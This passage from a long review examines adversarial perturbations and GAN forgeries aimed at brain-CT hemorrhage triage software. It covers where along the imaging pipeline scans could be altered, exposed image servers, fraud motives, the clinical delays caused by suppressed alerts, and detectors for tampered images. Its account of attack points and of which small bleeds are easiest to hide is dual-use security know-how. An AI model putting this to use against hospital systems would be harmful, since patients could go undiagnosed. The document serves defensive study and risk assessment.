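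The team also tested a simpler method, pasting real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans and mixing these with ten genuine cancer scans. One radiologist spotted all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake. This radiologist was looking for fakes, so the fair comparison is with the GAN's 60% success rate after the warning. Mirsky and colleagues instead contrast the result with their GAN's overall performance, which they describe as succeeding nearly every time.

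The attack could well succeed less often in a hospital. The test scans came from the same public collection as the GAN's training data, and scans from an unfamiliar machine might be harder to forge. Earlier scans or a biopsy could also contradict a forged cancer. The figures after the warning are rough because they come from only three readers and 20 scans.

### What the forgeries have to do with perturbations

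Mirsky and colleagues call their method an effective attack on the software as well as on the radiologists, but even a perfect detector would have reported a forged nodule, because the altered image really did show one. The study therefore adds no evidence that invisible changes can reverse a network's answer. The risk also depends on whether an attacker could get at the images, which the study does address.

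Bortsova and colleagues draw the same distinction and consider imperceptible perturbations the more likely attack on medical software. A forger needs a large training set and can't be sure the result will look real, whereas a small bounded change always looks like the original scan. This is a good argument if the attacker only needs to mislead the software, but the attacker has to forge the scan to deceive a radiologist as well.

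Forging a brain CT may be harder in some cases. A large hemorrhage pushes the surrounding brain aside, so an attacker who erased the blood would also have to move the brain back, which refilling a small cube can't do. A small hemorrhage or a faint early stroke would be easier to erase. The team used the same method to put tumours into MRI scans of healthy brains but did not test these on readers.

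### The path of a brain CT

An emergency head CT passes through several computers before a radiologist opens it. The scanner's workstation sends the files to the PACS, often through a gateway server that receives scans and forwards copies. One copy goes to the server that runs the lesion detector. The detector's result then goes to the PACS or a reading list. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist with one AI tool that writes into the PACS, another that posts a risk score in its own list and a third that needs a separate login.

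Hospitals arrange these steps differently. The table follows from the order given here, not from a survey of real installations.

| Point on the path | Who could change pixels | Who would see the altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and its workstation | Technicians, service engineers or an intruder who controls the workstation | Radiologist and network |
| Connection from the scanner | Anyone with access to that part of the network, if the traffic is unprotected | Both, unless the scanner sends separate copies and only one changes |
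| Gateway | Hospital IT staff, the supplier or an intruder with their access | Both if the change comes before copying, otherwise only one |
| PACS | PACS administrators, the supplier or an intruder with their access | The radiologist, and the network if it receives its copy afterwards |
| AI server | Hospital IT staff, the AI company or its cloud host | Only the network |
| Reading list | Nobody, since it holds no pixels | Nobody, but the order of scans can change |
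| Radiologist's workstation | Whoever controls that computer | Only the radiologist |

A perturbation has to be invisible only if the radiologist and the network see the same copy of the scan. An attacker who controls the AI server could give the network a healthy person's scan instead, or change the result. Someone who can edit the reading list can move an urgent scan down it without altering the image.

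The imperceptible attack is therefore useful mainly to someone who can change the scan before the copies separate but can't change the software's output. The device in the Ben-Gurion test was in roughly that position. Rounding would also be an obstacle for an attacker there, because the altered scan has to be sent as a normal CT file, with values in whole HU.

The same applies to people who supply images legitimately, such as a clinic that sends scans to an insurer. They control the pixels but have no access to the insurer's software, and they don't need to break into anything.

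An attacker who alters only one copy of a scan risks detection, because a hospital that compared the AI server's copy with the one in the PACS would find the difference. If the scan were altered before it was copied, both copies would contain the same change, and comparing them would not reveal it. A digital signature from the scanner could expose the change, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen one used in a PACS.

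### Exposed servers and attacks on radiology

Some image servers are open to the internet, so an attacker can reach them without going to the hospital. Ridley (2015), in *Image security remains 'significant global problem'*, reported a worldwide search that found nearly 2,800 DICOM servers without a firewall, more than 700 of them fully open to outside computers. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search for their 2019 paper.

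The problem persists. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* counted 3,627 DICOM servers on the public internet in November and December 2025. According to HIPAA Journal, a news site on health privacy, the servers were in more than 100 countries, with a third in the United States. Only about five servers, or 0.14% of the total, used TLS encryption. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) identified more than 30 systems in Britain that answered DICOM requests from the internet.

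These counts can't show a trend because the searches used different methods. The counts may also include decoys that security researchers set up to attract intruders. Both recent counts come from companies that sell security products, although that doesn't make them wrong.

Rapid7 tested only whether the systems responded and did not try to open patient records, so its results don't show whether an outsider could replace a scan. An attacker would also have to alter the scan before the software and the radiologist read it, which in an emergency may leave only minutes. Open servers are a more immediate danger to privacy. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found 45 million medical images freely accessible on more than 2,000 servers.

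Known attacks on radiology practices have mainly involved stolen data and shutdowns. In August 2025, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a breach at two practices in the American Northwest that affected 348,118 patients, and another at a Virginia group that affected more than 1.4 million. Hardner (2026) describes a long-established North Carolina practice that had so many problems after a breach that it closed and sold itself to a local hospital group.

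*Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, 2026) cites FBI figures showing that American healthcare organizations had 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025, the most of any critical sector. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of a society for imaging informatics, told Keen that nobody has published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. Chen also said that these attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to verify without the data.

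In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a security white paper endorsed by two American imaging societies. They warned that on-site and cloud systems, including AI, can create weak points, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*.

### Who would gain from an altered scan

Most of the proposed motives involve money. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked networks that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of moles. When they had full access to the networks, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on all three. One of their scenarios uses chest CT, though they did not attack any CT network. In this scenario, a company is testing a cancer drug, and the regulator requires a neural network to measure the tumours. The company adds a perturbation to the scans so that the network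 reports the result the company wants. The scans would still look normal if published.

The closest equivalent for brain CT would be a stroke trial in which software measured the damaged area before and after treatment. The company running the trial would have both the scans and a reason to change them.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, begin with existing fraud, which they estimate at $250 billion. Some American doctors already bill for more expensive services than they provided. If an insurer required a network to confirm each diagnosis from an image, a dishonest clinic might first submit other patients' images. The insurer could respond by checking that each image belonged to the right person. A perturbed image would pass that check because it still shows the patient's own anatomy. The perturbation would be especially hard to catch in borderline cases, where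 even experts disagree.

In one of the 2018 scenarios, an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a network finds a certain disease, so it perturbs the images of mild cases to avoid paying. The *Science* article adds a sympathetic case in which a doctor, sure that a patient needs an opioid, words the record so that the insurer's risk software approves the prescription.

Mirsky and colleagues list aims for such an attack, including murder, terrorism, sabotaging research and using a false cancer diagnosis to force a politician to step down. In their example of insurance fraud, a claimant stages an accident and then adds a small hemorrhage to their own brain scan. Most of these plans work only if a doctor believes the false image, so they require a convincing forgery. The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe requires only a change in the software's output, so an adversarial perturbation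 is enough.

A hemorrhage triage tool doesn't fit this second pattern well, because nobody gets paid according to its alerts. Someone might still attack it to harm patients or discredit the product, but the financial motive is weak unless insurers or trial sponsors start to rely on its output.

### Why it may be unlikely

Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis in the Netherlands, doubts that the threat is serious. In Communications of the ACM's *The Upside of Adversarial Attacks*, he argues that the attack would have to happen inside the scanner, which is unlikely. The images then go to a hospital database that protects their integrity, for instance with a hash, a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data change. He considers medical data better protected than most.

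The Ben-Gurion test is evidence against this. The team intercepted scans after they had left the scanner, and the supplier's comments suggest that many other hospitals were no better protected. A hash calculated when the image reaches the database would not reveal the change, because it would be calculated from the altered scan. Van Ginneken's description fits a well-run hospital, but he gives no evidence of how many hospitals meet it. He also co-authored the study by Bortsova and colleagues, which treats adversarial attacks as a potentially serious threat.

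A stronger objection is that criminals have little reason to change a triage score when easier crimes pay better. A ransomware gang can lock all of a hospital's systems at once and demand money, without knowing which lesion detector the hospital uses or whether a perturbation will survive resizing and rounding. Filipek (2026), in *Healthcare Cyberattacks Are Changing*, describes how attackers now use downtime to put pressure on hospitals. One hospital executive told Keen that after a major attack, the forensic investigation alone can take at least a week.

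Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a gang could alter a few scans, then demand payment for revealing which ones. The threat would be frightening because doctors could no longer trust any image in the archive. But the hospital could restore the archive from a clean backup if it had one, and the gang would have to build a forgery tool to gain what ordinary ransomware already provides.

This objection is weaker for insiders and fraudsters. A clinic that cheats an insurer wants to avoid attention and keep the payments coming, so it has no use for ransomware. A trial sponsor already holds the scans. An employee with a grudge against one patient might not harm that patient by shutting down the hospital's systems. For all of them, the alternative to altering scans is ordinary fraud or violence, which is often easier too.

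### Whether it has happened

None of the breaches above is a confirmed case of someone altering a patient's scan to mislead a doctor or a program. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, likewise wrote that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research, so the two sources are not independent. Both statements are now seven years old.

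Even a plausible report would count as a confirmed case only if it named the hospital and an authority or major news organization had checked the facts.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that the attack is rare, since criminals have had years to try it. The evidence is weaker than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a ransom demand. Hemorrhage software misses some bleeding even without an attack, so a hospital would probably attribute a miss caused by a perturbation to ordinary software error. Without a trusted copy of the original scan, it could not easily detect the tampering.

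## A hemorrhage triage tool that gives the wrong answer

BriefCase, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, is a well-documented hemorrhage triage tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for hemorrhage in 2018 and cleared a retrained version in 2022. Aidoc's product summary, *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, lists it as available in the United States, the European Union, Britain and several other countries. Its regulatory documents and independent tests give a fair idea of how a wrong answer, whether or not an attacker caused it, would affect a patient.

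### What the tool does and what doctors see

According to the 2022 clearance (reproduced in Innolitics, 2022), the software collects scans at the hospital, uses the text labels in the DICOM files to select suitable ones, removes details that identify the patient and analyses the images on a cloud server. If it suspects a hemorrhage, it adds a line to a feed on the doctor's screen, after an average of 33.5 seconds. Hovering over the line brings up a small, low-quality image captioned "not for diagnostic use", with no mark to show where the blood might be. The doctor then opens the full scan in the PACS. Aidoc's intended users include emergency physicians and neurosurgeons as well as radiologists.

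The feed shows only suspected cases, so if an attacker hid a hemorrhage from the network, the doctor would see no message, just as for a healthy brain. An attacker who could edit the file's labels might get the same result by making the software skip the scan, without computing a perturbation.

The FDA cleared the tool for setting priorities, not for diagnosis. Scans without an alert stay in the normal queue, and a radiologist still has to read every scan in full. The company makes the same commitment for a related tool for finding blocked arteries, cleared in May 2026 (FDA, 2026). So an attack on the software alone can change when a radiologist reads a scan, but it can't prevent the scan from being read.

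### How often it is wrong without an attack

In the company's study for the 2022 clearance, the tool had a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% on 220 scans. Those percentages fit 104 scans with bleeding and 116 without, which is a far higher share with bleeding than among emergency department scans.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic set of 3,902 consecutive emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 (4.5%) showed bleeding. They sent the scans to three companies and compared the results with the original reports. A trainee on call had usually read each scan first, and a second radiologist had checked it within a few days.

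| Reader | Hemorrhages found, of 176 | False alarms, of 3,726 scans without bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 152 (86.4%) | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 168 (95.5%) | 17 |
| Aidoc | 159 (90.3%) | 39 |
| First radiologist with ideal use of Aidoc | 169 (96.0%) | 21 |

Aidoc's specificity was 99.0%. The other two products, whose makers asked to remain anonymous, found only 61.4% and 63.6% of the hemorrhages. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, an October 2026 review, pooled 51 studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%.

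Nobody rechecked the scans that both radiologists and all three products had passed as clear, so every sensitivity in the table may be slightly too high. The study also tested the software on old scans, not in daily use.

### How long a hidden hemorrhage would wait

Without an alert, a scan stays in the normal reading queue. In the study for the 2018 clearance, summarised by Innolitics (2018), doctors normally took an average of 72.6 minutes to open a scan, while the alert arrived after 4.5 minutes. The 68.1-minute difference overstates the time an alert saves, because someone still has to respond to it.

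Queueing theory gives another estimate. Suppose one radiologist reads all the scans, which arrive at random and take equally long on average, and finishes the current scan before turning to one with an alert. Let W be the average wait without the software, ρ the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, and q the share of scans with an alert. Then:

wait with an alert = W × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρq)

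wait without an alert = W / (1 − ρq)

The table uses W = 72.6 minutes and assumes that the radiologist is busy 90% of the time.

| Share of scans with an alert | Wait with an alert | Wait without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73 minutes |
| 5% (Aidoc in Stockholm) | 8 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 31% | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 132 minutes |
| All | 73 minutes | – |

At the Stockholm alert rate, a forced false negative would delay the patient's care by about 68 minutes. If the radiologist were busy only 80% of the time, the delay would be about an hour.

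Scans without an alert also wait three or four minutes longer than they would without the software, because when a doctor reads one scan sooner, others have to wait. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on scheduling patients, makes the same point about AI triage in general. The clearance states that the tool does not deprioritize any scan, which is true in the sense that it leaves the normal queue alone.

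The measured effect was much smaller in one hospital. Savage and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested Aidoc's tool on nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the average turnaround was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* specifies that these times are for scans with bleeding. If alerts saved no time in that hospital, suppressing one would have added no delay on average.

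Kim, Jang and Oh found in 2025 that radiologists at another hospital did read hemorrhage scans sooner, and changed their reading order considerably, after the hospital introduced alert software.

The likely delay in reading a scan with a hidden hemorrhage therefore ranges from nothing to a little over an hour, depending on queue length and whether staff act on alerts. Patients who are obviously very ill would probably be delayed least, because their doctors will phone the radiologist or look at the scan themselves. Someone with a headache and a small bleed could wait longer, since nobody is in a hurry to open that scan.

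### What a false alarm would do

A single forced false positive does little harm to the queue. In the example above, each scan takes about eight minutes to read, and about eight scans are waiting at any time. A healthy person's scan with a false alert would jump ahead of most of them and delay each by eight minutes.

That matters most if one of the delayed patients has an urgent condition that the software doesn't look for. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled a radiologist who reads brain scans with one or more triage tools, and found that the tools can substantially delay patients with other urgent conditions. Some hospitals might also rank the alerts, for instance by putting blocked arteries ahead of bleeding. A false alarm for a blocked artery would then delay even patients with a correct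 hemorrhage alert.

An attacker could also flood the list with false alarms. If half of all scans had an alert, a scan with a hemorrhage that the software caught would still wait only 13 minutes in this model, while one with a hemorrhage it missed would wait 132 minutes. The model leaves out how doctors would react. After enough false alarms, they may stop responding to alerts, and the alerts would then save no time.

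Some tools come close to this without an attack. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested an older version of another product, RAPID ICH, on 844 emergency scans in Denmark. It raised 55 correct alerts and 203 false ones, giving the 31% alert rate in the table. They warn that so many false alarms can lead to alert fatigue. The manufacturer has since released a version that did much better in its own clearance study.

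A false alert could lead a doctor to make the wrong treatment decision before anyone reads the full scan. Järlevi and colleagues mention that doctors might withhold blood thinners from older patients. An emergency doctor might also delay giving a stroke patient the clot-dissolving drug. Many of Aidoc's false alarms in Stockholm came from normal anatomy that a radiologist would easily dismiss. An alarm caused by a perturbation might take longer to dismiss, because the radiologist would find nothing to explain it and the preview image doesn't show where to look.

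### If a negative result ended the review

Some developers tune their software to make negative results as dependable as possible. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) tested one such algorithm in Würzburg and described it as a "reliable exclusion tool" for triage. The algorithm's negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 99.2%.

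Negative predictive value can make a triage tool sound safer than it is, because it depends heavily on how many patients have no hemorrhage. Aidoc's was 99.5% in Stockholm, although it missed nearly one hemorrhage in ten. A program that never raised an alert would have scored 95.5% on the same scans, so an attacker who suppressed every alert would lower the figure by only four percentage points.

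The Würzburg study still treats the algorithm as a triage aid, not a final diagnosis, so a forced false negative would only delay the human reading. If a hospital let a negative result replace that reading, nobody would look for the hemorrhage unless the patient got worse. Even without an attack, a hospital using Aidoc's tool this way on the Stockholm scans would have missed 17 hemorrhages in five months.

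*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a multicentre study, rules out using the software alone, mainly because the software raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without bleeding, compared with 0.17% for radiologists. If an attack is possible, negative results are the bigger problem, because a doctor can check an alarm but has no prompt to check a scan the software didn't flag.

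The same thing could happen informally. An emergency doctor on a night shift who receives no alert might assume the scan shows no hemorrhage, although the tool is not cleared for that use.

### Whether a radiologist would still find the lesion

An imperceptible perturbation leaves the blood as bright as before, about 15 HU above grey matter, so a radiologist who reads the full scan can still find it. But radiologists also miss hemorrhages. In the Stockholm data, the first radiologist missed 24 of 176, and Aidoc flagged 17 of those. If the radiologist had accepted every correct alert, only seven would have been missed. An attacker who suppressed every alert would therefore raise the share missed at the first reading from 4% to 14%. This is an upper estimate of the damage, because in practice a radiologist might dismiss some correct alerts. The second radiologist found 16 of the 24, but only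 after a few days, which is a long time for a hemorrhage to go untreated.

The hemorrhages the radiologists overlooked were mostly very small, shallow bleeds near the top of the brain. The software probably scores small bleeds closer to its threshold, so a smaller perturbation would hide them. If so, the attack would work best on the bleeds that radiologists are most likely to miss without an alert.

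All this assumes that radiologists look as carefully with the software as without it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

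| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but it may be smaller for hemorrhage triage. A wrong rating on a scale with several levels does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The radiologists also saw a definite suggestion for every image, whereas Aidoc's tool shows nothing when it finds no blood. A missing alert probably influences people less than a wrong suggestion does. But the radiologists still followed the experimental software when it was wrong on nearly a third of the later images, and radiologists could put more trust in a hospital tool that is usually right.

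In the Alabama study of brain CT, radiologists had a sensitivity of 98.6% without the software and 98.9% with it, but the study could not have detected over-reliance on the software. When the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers took the shared answer as correct, and neuroradiologists reviewed only the 447 scans on which they disagreed. A hemorrhage that a radiologist overlooked because the software had missed it therefore counted as a correct negative, and a false alarm that a radiologist believed counted as a correct diagnosis. The radiologists' specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% with the software, but over-reliance can't explain this, because the study could count a radiologist's false alarm only if the software had disagreed.

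*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that radiologists diagnosed all 45 hemorrhages that the software missed, and the software flagged all 12 that the radiologists missed. This suggests that the radiologists still checked the scans themselves. However, any study with no way to identify hemorrhages that both missed would show the same pattern.

A better test would have the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used this design. Nine radiologists checked 20 MRI scans for bulging brain arteries, with at least four weeks between readings. That experiment studied false alarms, so a study of hidden hemorrhages would need brain CT scans with visible bleeding that the software had failed to flag.

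### Whether a radiologist would notice the tampering

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested the ability to notice that someone has altered a scan, which is different from the ability to find a lesion. Working at the University of Pittsburgh, they trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms from 1,284 women. They then used GANs, the type of image generator used to forge the lung scans that fooled radiologists in Israel, to insert cancer into normal mammograms and remove it from others.

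The network had classified 363 of the original test images correctly. When these images were altered, it changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it did so on 209 of 319.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side before judging 440 new images.

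| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After | Real images recognised, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Experience did not predict success, and the training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years spotted more altered images afterwards but failed to recognise half of the real ones as real, so the training mainly made this radiologist more suspicious. Even the best radiologist failed to recognise 6% of real images as real before training. In a hospital where tampering is rare, that rate would produce about 60 false suspicions per 1,000 scans.

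These results do not measure whether people can see a change of 1 HU or less, because the GANs redrew breast tissue and the radiologists were looking for flaws in visible anatomy. Mammograms also have no HU scale. A perturbation of 0.3 to 1 HU on a head CT would be well below the scanner's noise, so radiologists would probably spot far fewer than 29% of such scans. The 69.1% does not apply to perturbations either, because the visible content of the images had changed, as it had with the forged lung nodules.

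Zhou and colleagues argue that invisible noise may be easier for an expert to catch than a forgery, because the software's answer contradicts what the image shows. This is a good argument when the tool gives an answer on every scan. With a triage tool, the contradiction appears only when a radiologist opens a scan that had no alert and finds blood. The radiologist can then correct the diagnosis, but would probably take the missing alert for an ordinary software error.

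## Detectors that look for altered scans

A radiologist can't see a change of 1 HU, but a program might find it. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which programs did far better than human specialists at spotting perturbed chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Such a program, called a detector, runs alongside the lesion software and reports whether an image seems altered. Because a detector doesn't have to work out the right diagnosis, Dong and colleagues separate detection from defences that try to get the right answer despite the attack.

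*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* is about detecting forged tumours, which is a different task from detecting adversarial perturbations. No published study appears to have tested a perturbation detector on brain CT, so the evidence comes from lung CT, brain MRI, X-rays and photographs.

### A second network trained on attacked images

The most direct method is to show a network many clean and attacked images and let it learn the difference. The Yale team behind the attacks on cancer classifiers did this in 2023 with the same three kinds of image. They proceeded in four steps:

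1. They trained a cancer classifier and then left it unchanged.
2. They attacked every training image with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is close to PGD but always starts from the original image.
3. They trained a second network on the clean and attacked images, labelled as such.
4. They tested it on new images, half of them clean and half attacked with FGSM, PGD or BIM.

The team compared five detectors. Two were complete image networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet. The other three were simpler programs that used features from a DenseNet, the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. One of these was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table gives the accuracy of three of the detectors at ε = 0.004, where guessing would give 50%.

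| Images and attack | ResNet | DenseNet | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, FGSM | 99.3% | 99.0% | 93.9% |
| Lung CT, PGD | 100% | 99.7% | 90.6% |
| Lung CT, BIM | 99.2% | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| Mammography, FGSM | 100% | 99.7% | 58.8% |
| Mammography, PGD | 100% | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| Mammography, BIM | 100% | 98.7% | 61.7% |
| Brain MRI, FGSM | 73.3% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| Brain MRI, PGD | 90.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
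| Brain MRI, BIM | 85.8% | 75.8% | 70.9% |

The ResNet was almost perfect on lung CT and mammograms but much less reliable on brain MRI. Of the three detectors, the random forest was the best on MRI scans altered with FGSM and by far the worst on mammograms. How well a detector worked on one kind of image did not predict how well it would work on another, so the lung CT results are weak evidence for brain CT.

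These accuracies combine missed attacks with false alarms, and the paper doesn't report the two separately, but some results allow an estimate. A fourth detector, a support vector machine, scored the same 84.1% on MRI against all three attacks at ε = 0.008. The most likely reason is that it caught every attacked image and made all its mistakes on clean ones. It would then have raised false alarms on 32% of clean images. By the same reasoning, the random forest, which scored 97.9% in those tests, would have raised false alarms on about 4%.

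For the ResNet on MRI, the detector's best score in any test was 92.2%. If the team used the same detector and the same clean images in every test, that score implies false alarms on at most 16% of clean images. The detector would then have caught between 80% and 96% of PGD attacks at ε = 0.004, but only 47% to 62% of FGSM attacks.

Even the detector with a perfect score on lung CT could raise false alarms in a hospital. It raised none on roughly 870 clean nodules, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000 scans.

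The team also measured how much the ResNet detector helped the cancer classifier. On the mixed test set, the classifier alone was right about half the time. When the detector rejected suspicious images first, the score rose to 75.6% for CT, 76.4% for mammography and 74.1% for MRI. The score excludes attacked images that the detector rejects and counts rejected clean images as errors, so a perfect detector would restore the classifier's normal accuracy. The ResNet detector did so for CT and mammography. For MRI, its mistakes left the score 18 percentage points below the normal accuracy of 92.4%. With adversarial training alone, the classifier scored 87.9% on MRI, and adding the detector lowered this to 80.0%.

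The detectors did worse on smaller perturbations. The paper argues that these are also less harmful, but the team's earlier results only partly support this. Even at ε = 0.001, PGD had made the lung CT classifier less accurate than guessing. Training the detector on smaller perturbations helps until the clean and attacked images become too similar for it to learn anything.

### Why attacks on medical images may stand out

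Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that attacks on medical images (retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions) were easier to make and easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs. With BIM or PGD, a perturbation of one grey level in 256, which would be at most 0.31 HU in the brain window of a CT scan, reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three image types.

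Ma and colleagues give two reasons why attacks on medical images are easy to make. Medical images are full of biological texture, so a network responds to large areas that have nothing to do with the disease. The networks are also far larger than the task requires. When the researchers changed an image slightly in different directions, the loss rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs, which they attribute to the oversized networks.

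Their comparison with photographs is open to doubt. They cite a bound of more than eight grey levels for attacks on photographs, but that figure is for attacks that force one particular wrong answer out of many, while their own attacks only had to make the network wrong. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran BIM attacks of this easier kind on everyday photographs. The attacks succeeded on all 100 test images with a change of about one grey level, so the photographs were no harder to attack than the medical images. The two teams used different networks, but the result suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from the type of attack.

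The detection results are more convincing. One of the detectors measures how close an image's features lie to those of normal training images in the class that the network has chosen:

density(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the list of features for the image x, x′ runs over the training images in that class, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An attacked image that the network classifies as healthy tends to lie far from truly healthy images, so its density is low. This detector had an AUC above 0.99 for every attack on every kind of image. A random forest that used the features directly had an AUC of at least 0.98.

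According to Ma and colleagues, attacks on medical images are easy to detect because they shift the area that most influences the network from the lesion to places irrelevant to the diagnosis. In an attacked photograph of a cat, that area moved only from the ear to the face. A normal medical image also activates only a small part of the network's internal map, so extra activity elsewhere stands out.

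Activity outside the lesion may be a weaker sign of tampering in hemorrhage networks, because the heat maps of Burduja and colleagues often highlighted areas away from the bleeding on unaltered scans. Ma and colleagues also warn that their detectors might do worse against attacks that make more use of the diseased area.

Ma and colleagues report that detectors trained on FGSM or PGD alone identified all the other attacks with an AUC of 1.00. That would be valuable, since a hospital can't know which attack to expect. But they trained and tested these detectors on versions of the same images, so every clean image in the test was also in the training data. A fair test would use images from new patients.

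The random forest detected altered scans very well for Ma and colleagues but did poorly on the Yale mammograms. One difference is that Ma and colleagues took the features from the attacked network, whereas the Yale team took them from a separate DenseNet. If that explains the gap, a detector would work best with features from the lesion software's own network. A hospital that buys a closed product can't access those features, so the manufacturer would have to build the detector.

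### Adding random noise

A detector can also work without any training on attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had noticed that random noise usually returned an attacked image to its original answer, and they built a detector on this in their 2026 study. The program scores the image from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased), adds weak random noise and scores it again. It repeats this eight times with fresh noise and takes the median, so that one unlucky draw doesn't decide the result. If the score has changed by more than a threshold θ, the program reports an attack:

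θ = 2 × std(t)

t stands for the changes that the same noise causes in clean images, and std is their standard deviation. If those changes follow a normal distribution, about 5% of clean images will exceed the threshold.

The tests used chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three network designs for each. One of the four attacks was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the network's answer. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacked images that the program detected, then the share of clean images on which it raised a false alarm, both averaged over the three designs.

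| Attack | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.4% / 4.3% | 94.4% / 2.6% | 88.5% / 3.5% | 93.1% / 3.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% / 3.8% | 96.8% / 2.1% | 93.3% / 3.5% | 95.1% / 3.1% |
| PGD | 95.6% / 3.4% | 97.2% / 2.3% | 94.0% / 3.6% | 95.6% / 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% / 2.1% | 98.3% / 1.3% | 91.8% / 4.1% | 95.4% / 2.5% |

Overall the program detected 94.8% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean images. The lowest detection rate for any single network was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs.

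The test favoured the detector. The best noise level ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 across networks and was only 0.01 for DeepFool, and the table appears to use the best level in each case. A hospital would have to choose one level without knowing the attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska recommend 0.03 as a general setting. The attacks also stopped as soon as the network's output changed, which left many images barely over the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back.

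They also left out failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified before any attack. For one network on chest X-rays, they repeated the test with the failed attacks included, and the detection rate fell to 86.1%. A failed attack doesn't change the diagnosis, so this drop matters less than it seems to. On the images where the network was most confident, the detection rate was 98.0%, with 1.8% false alarms.

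In the brain window, noise of 0.03 is 2.4 HU. Combined with the 3.4 HU of scanner noise in a conventional head scan, it gives 4.2 HU, about what the scanner would produce at two-thirds of the dose. A good hemorrhage network should usually tolerate that. But Kuo and colleagues describe head CT as having low signal-to-noise, poor contrast and tiny abnormalities. An unaltered scan with a small bleed may score close to the software's threshold, where extra noise changes the score most. Many of the false alarms would probably be on scans like this. A radiologist ought to look at those scans soon anyway, but the alarms would be weak evidence of tampering.

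The method also depends on how the network responds to an attack. In the linear hemorrhage example, the noise would leave the attack almost intact, and the program would have little to detect.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing detects attacks by simplifying the image. Xu, Evans and Qi reasoned that images contain much more detail than a network needs, and that an attacker uses the surplus. Their program runs the network on the original image and on simplified copies, and reports an attack if the answers differ too much.

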